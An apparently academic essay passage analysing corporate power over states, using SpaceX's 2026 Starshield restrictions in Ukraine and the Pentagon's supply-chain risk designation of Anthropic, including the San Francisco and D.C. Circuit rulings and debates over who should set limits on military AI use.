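On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukrainian Starshield terminals began to lose their connection when they moved fast. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reports that troops had to cancel combat missions. The speed limit changed from day to day and was 60 to 80 kilometres per hour at its strictest, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The limit also hampered the drones Ukraine uses to intercept Russian attack drones. Full service returned on 24 October.

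Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to limit Ukraine's Starshield service had come from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). At the time, Washington was pressing Kyiv to stop its strikes on Russian oil refineries. Another senior official denied that the president had made the request, and the White House cited a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Musk first said that the US government decides such limits. After the service returned, he said that SpaceX had enforced its own terms and closed a gap that Ukrainian troops had used for drone strikes, as Zoria (2026) reports in *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*.

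If Reuters's sources are right, the episode is a clear example of Farrell and Newman's theory, in which a state uses a company's hub to pressure a dependent country. If Musk's later statement is the whole truth, SpaceX restricted an army in wartime on its own authority, as it had near Kherson. The evidence for a White House role is stronger, because three officials described it and Musk's first explanation also suggested it. But nobody has publicly identified the person who gave the order.

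The result for Ukrainian soldiers was the same in either case. Whoever controlled the network had power over them, but SpaceX's ownership did not settle who controlled it. The strong version of the argument tends to treat a company's power over its foreign users as the same as its power over its home government, which can be much smaller.

### How long does dependence last?

The main disagreement is over how long a company's power lasts. A company whose power ends when its customer finds a substitute is a supplier with a temporary monopoly, but the power may last if the customer's dependence makes a substitute harder to find.

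Abels finds that states try to regain their independence when other ways of protecting themselves fail. China and the European Union chose to build constellations of their own, while the United States relied on its economic importance to SpaceX to keep the company cooperative. Building takes a long time. Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, lists the alternatives:

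- The Franco-British network OneWeb has more than 600 satellites, but its terminals are heavy and can cost $10,000. Even the new backpack model weighs about nine kilograms.
- The EU's planned constellation, IRIS², is to have 348 satellites, and the first will not launch before 2029.
- The Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia signed an agreement with Ukraine's defence ministry in October 2026 to explore a separate network. They expect to launch the first satellites of their wider programme in 2028.
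- Ukraine's own network consists of one test satellite, which a Ukrainian and a Danish company built.

The test satellite reached orbit on a SpaceX rocket, and SpaceX is also due to launch OneWeb's next 32 satellites. A state can therefore stop relying on Starlink and still depend on SpaceX's rockets. *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) reports that the search for alternatives has spread through NATO.

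Software has been easier to replace. *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025) argues that relying on companies such as Palantir shifts sovereign authority from states to corporations, but it also describes a counterexample. In February 2022, Ukraine lacked its own software for combining battlefield information and accepted help from private firms. It later developed Delta, which began as a digital map and now serves most of its military.

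A company may also be able to delay its own replacement. According to a policy analysis by the Austrian institute oiip, Big Tech influences every stage of American policy, from research funding to the software that carries out government functions, and the resulting dependence could become state capture. State capture is a forecast, and Europe's satellite plans are evidence that governments can still recognise a dependence and pay to reduce it. But calling a company's power temporary can be misleading, because replacing its infrastructure can take years and a shutdown of a few hours can matter in a battle. By December 2026, Ukraine had relied on Starlink for almost five years, and the larger alternatives were at least two years away.

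### Is infrastructure just another form of capital?

A defender of the assemblage concept could reply that none of this requires a new theory, because a satellite network is one more form of capital in Bourdieu's sense. SpaceX's network gave it a great deal of leverage over Ukraine, which had no substitute, but less over Washington, which could counter with contracts and legal authority. This reply explains the difference between Kherson in 2022 and the White House's apparent role in 2026 better than a general claim of corporate autonomy does.

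An ordinary list of who holds which capital does not show that control of infrastructure can reduce the value of everyone else's resources at once. Shell's money gave the company influence over the Nigerian police, who would still have had their guns and legal authority without it. When Starlink stopped working near Kherson, however, Ukrainian gunners still had artillery but struggled to aim it.

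The concept of security assemblages can account for the problem if analysts also ask how long each party would need to replace what the others provide. They can estimate this before a dispute begins, so the explanation is not circular. It also gives a testable prediction that SpaceX's influence over Ukraine should decline as other networks become usable at the front, even if Starlink remains the largest.

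### Are AI models infrastructure?

*Infrastructural Ordering* argues that owning infrastructure gives companies power of their own. It defines infrastructures as systems that others must rely on to act, and includes Starlink and the general-purpose models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Research on the war in Ukraine has not tested this claim for AI developers, so applying its findings to them is an inference.

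The finding that applies best to AI companies is that the provider of a continuing service keeps control over it. An army that buys a tank can drive it without the maker's consent, but an army that uses a model on the developer's servers depends on the developer every day. The developer can change the model, restrict it or enforce its terms after officers have built their work around it, much as SpaceX did with drones. Schroeder's finding about money probably applies too, because a developer that needs government revenue is less free to refuse than one that donates its service.

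The argument from scarcity applies much less well to AI developers. A rival to Starlink needs hundreds of satellites and the rockets to launch them, whereas the Pentagon could choose among four AI developers in 2025. An army can also run a model with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama, on its own computers, where the developer cannot switch it off. A developer may be hard to replace if its model can do something no other can, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could at first, but that advantage lasts only until competitors catch up.

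Changing models still takes work, because staff have to test the new one, connect it to classified data and learn where it fails. The work grows when a model is built into a larger system for handling intelligence or planning operations. The owner of that system, or of the cloud it runs on, may be harder to replace than the model's developer. The Pentagon's move to replace Anthropic's model Claude is the closest test so far of how much power a developer has when a customer wants to stop using its model.

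## The case that the state still decides: the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Most descriptions of companies and governments producing security together come from times when the two sides agreed. A sceptic can object that such times reveal little about power, because nobody knows what would have happened if the company had refused. Governments may share security work with companies only while it suits them, and keep the power to command a company or exclude it. Words such as "assemblage" and "partnership" would then hide that power, which is the most important fact about the arrangement.

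If the state still decides, then when an AI developer and its home government want different things, the government should get its way or manage without the developer. It would count against this view if the government gave in, or if it could not do without the developer's model. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over Claude tested this.

### From contract to ban

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that the company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two restrictions. Customers could not use Claude for "lethal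 autonomous warfare" or for "mass surveillance of Americans".

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports that Anthropic later gave the court, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about the part Anthropic's technology had played. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding, but a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, wrote that it "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Also in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Under such a clause, the developer cannot prohibit any government use of its model that the law allows.

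Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the clause. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told defence contractors to end all business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days.

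### Two designations and two courts

A supply-chain risk designation is a US government finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it excludes the product from defence systems. Hegseth issued two against Anthropic at about the same time. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the designations rest on different laws, as it explained in its brief to the appeals court (Anthropic, 2026).

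| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge suspended it | 8 April: the judges left it in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the judge set it aside | 25 September: the judges upheld it, 2–1 |

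The San Francisco case also covered the wider orders of 27 February. Judge Rita Lin's first ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, gives examples of their reach. Under the orders, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not have worked for the military.

In August, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record of reasons "slim". Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing before punishing it. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products.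 She cancelled the measures and permanently barred the government from enforcing them, which was all the relief Anthropic had sought, according to Gellis and Masnick on the technology blog Techdirt.

The appeals court was more reluctant to intervene. In April, while the United States was at war, it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains vital AI. In September, they said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law but did not have to follow them under the broader one.

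On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

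### Why continued training counted as a risk

Section 4713 lets the head of an agency exclude a product when doing so is necessary to reduce supply-chain risk and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The law defines this risk as the chance that "any person" will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation in order to spy on, deny or disrupt its use.

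In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, applied this definition to the way Anthropic makes Claude. The company trains the model to follow a constitution, a written set of principles on matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. It has also blocked the model from some tasks, such as making biological weapons. Katsas noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

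Anthropic replied that it had no "back door" or remote "kill switch". According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, the company's lawyer had told the San Francisco court that it cannot alter Claude once the model is on government systems, and the government's lawyer did not dispute this. Katsas and Rao, however, saw the risk in later versions. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour again each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon could either keep an old model that would soon fall behind or accept an update whose limits Anthropic had chosen.

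The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer suggested a gentler measure at the hearing in May, in which the government would stop doing business with the company. The majority answered that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow inquiry into every use of Claude by every main contractor. It rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because it supported regulating AI.

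The argument from training is factually sound, since a developer controls the next version of its model. But it applies to every developer that trains its models to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas also stressed at the hearing that Claude was unpredictable, and that Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Axios points out that this is not unusual among AI models. If ordinary training counts as manipulation, a defence secretary could designate almost any AI company, and a company's best protection would be to accept the secretary's terms.

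Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented for much the same reason. She read "manipulate" in light of the words before it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. She wrote that Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

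The wording partly supports the majority, because "maliciously" qualifies only one item in the list and Congress could have put it before "manipulate" too. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with Henderson on the law's purpose. He argues that the majority relied on a dictionary, while Congress's statements describe threats different from the one the Pentagon saw in Anthropic.

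### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut the budget, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. A supplier that can block a lawful operation has therefore taken a decision that belongs to officials. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in April that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that supplies a critical system and then "reserves control over lawful military uses" of it, because commanders cannot be sure that the system will work.

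This argument holds even if the company's limits are wise, because somebody still has to interpret them, and "autonomous warfare" has no obvious boundary. The crews of Chevron's patrol boats had a similar problem judging when an emergency had begun. An "any lawful use" clause gives the job of interpretation to the government in advance.

Anthropic's best argument is that it stated its terms openly. The Pentagon could read the two restrictions before it signed and could stop buying if it disliked them. Anthropic objected to a penalty that went far beyond losing the government's business, to which it never claimed a right. The penalty included a label that Lin described as one for adversaries of the United States, and Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. "Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because legislation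 on AI surveillance and weapons lags behind the technology, and the government's own lawyers often decide in secret what existing law allows.

The two arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. The democratic argument justifies refusing to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could refuse. It also gives the Pentagon a reason to go somewhat further, since cancelling one contract would not remove Claude from software that other contractors supply. But it does not justify stopping an arts agency from using Claude on its website. Lin therefore had strong grounds for her ruling on the wider ban, while the case before the appeals court is harder to decide. It depends on whether the Pentagon needed to label Anthropic a risk in order to remove Claude from its contractors' systems, or could have required the removal in their contracts.

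### Expertise against legal authority

The judges argued in terms of procurement and constitutional law, so applying the assemblage concept to the dispute is an inference. Anthropic does seem to have been a security actor before the break, because it had the real say that distinguishes a member of an assemblage from an ordinary supplier. Its restrictions had changed what government users could do with Claude, and the government says that an overseas operation raised the question of what those restrictions allowed.

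In Bourdieu's terms, Anthropic's main capital was expertise, especially its ability to train a model the military wanted. The Pentagon had money, legal authority and the standing to speak for national security. Anthropic also had some public legitimacy. The appeals opinion lists fifteen outside briefs supporting the company, from former judges, retired military leaders, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google, among others, while the government had one, from Thayer.

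The value of these resources varied by court. In San Francisco, the court treated Anthropic's public criticism of the government as constitutionally protected and required the Pentagon to justify itself with evidence. In Washington, the judges gave great weight to the defence secretary's judgement of danger, and the fifteen briefs did not prevent a ruling against the company. This fits Bourdieu's claim that the value of capital depends on the field, although a lawyer would attribute the difference to the wording of two statutes.

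The dispute also moved the line between public and private. The "any lawful use" clause lets officials, rather than the company, decide which military uses are acceptable. The appeals ruling goes further by treating how a company trains its product, normally a private business decision, as a possible threat to the state. But private firms still develop the models the Pentagon buys.

### What the 180 days reveal

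The order of 6 March gave the Pentagon until early September to remove Claude. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in calling a product dangerous while requiring its maker to keep supplying it for up to six months. Lin saw similar contradictions in the government's earlier threat to obtain Claude under the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply the military, and in its continued negotiations with Anthropic after the ban.

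The government would not have needed any of this if it could have stopped using Claude at once. Still, its dependence was shallow compared with Ukraine's dependence on Starlink. An official set the 180-day limit, so it is only a rough guide to how long replacement takes, but it suggests that the Pentagon expected to replace Claude in months.

It could expect this because it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks the day after Hegseth's deadline. The presence of rivals made Anthropic's refusal less damaging to the Pentagon, and the designation served as a warning to them. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the department. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range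 of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk.

The state-centred view's prediction was therefore largely right. The Pentagon ended Anthropic's say in its operations within two weeks, and the company could not prevent it. But the Pentagon never obtained Claude without the two restrictions, as it had asked. It had the power to exclude the company but has not so far shown that it could make the company comply. The state also did not act as one body, since a federal judge cancelled much of what the president and the defence secretary had ordered.

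### Would a simpler explanation do?

Much of the dispute can be explained without assemblage theory. A large buyer with several sellers can reject one seller's terms, and a seller with many other customers can turn down the buyer. This bargaining explains the refusal in February and the Pentagon's confidence that it could manage without Anthropic. Procurement law explains the rest of the outcome. The law blog Notice & Comment notes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary channels but chose a rarely used statute, and the breadth of that statute largely decided the case in Washington.

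The assemblage concept is more useful for explaining what the parties fought over. They disagreed about who decides which uses of force and surveillance are acceptable, not about price or the quality of the model. That question seldom comes up when an army buys trucks. The concept also draws attention to those outside the contract. Palantir's work brought Claude into the dispute over the Maduro operation, and contractors now have to enforce the ban on the Pentagon's behalf. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports lawyers' advice that contractors should consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, which would extend the exclusion beyond what the appeals court approved. But an analyst could not have predicted who won from the concept alone, without knowing the law and the number of alternative suppliers.

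### How much depends on American law?

In peacetime, the US government usually has to attract companies with money, access or appeals to patriotism. The Defense Production Act is an exception, but it is uncertain whether the government could use it to force a developer to retrain a model. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden (2026) argues that the Constitution would forbid this. He relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2023 that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. To satisfy the Pentagon, he writes, Anthropic would have had to create new Claude models that accept the disputed uses. No court has ruled on this argument in Anthropic's case, and a military system is less obviously speech than a wedding website is.

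Chinese law gives the state more direct means of control. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the government requisition civilian resources. Courts answer to the Communist Party, so a developer that sued the defence ministry would have little chance of winning. Officials can also punish a company without a designation. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group about ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech.

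Even under these powers, Chinese companies are more than instruments of the state. The government also courts private firms with subsidies and contracts, because it cannot create by order the expertise that its own institutes lack. But a dispute like Anthropic's would probably stay out of public view in China and end with the company giving way. In the United States, Anthropic could refuse in public, win in one court, lose in another and keep selling Claude to other customers with its restrictions in place.
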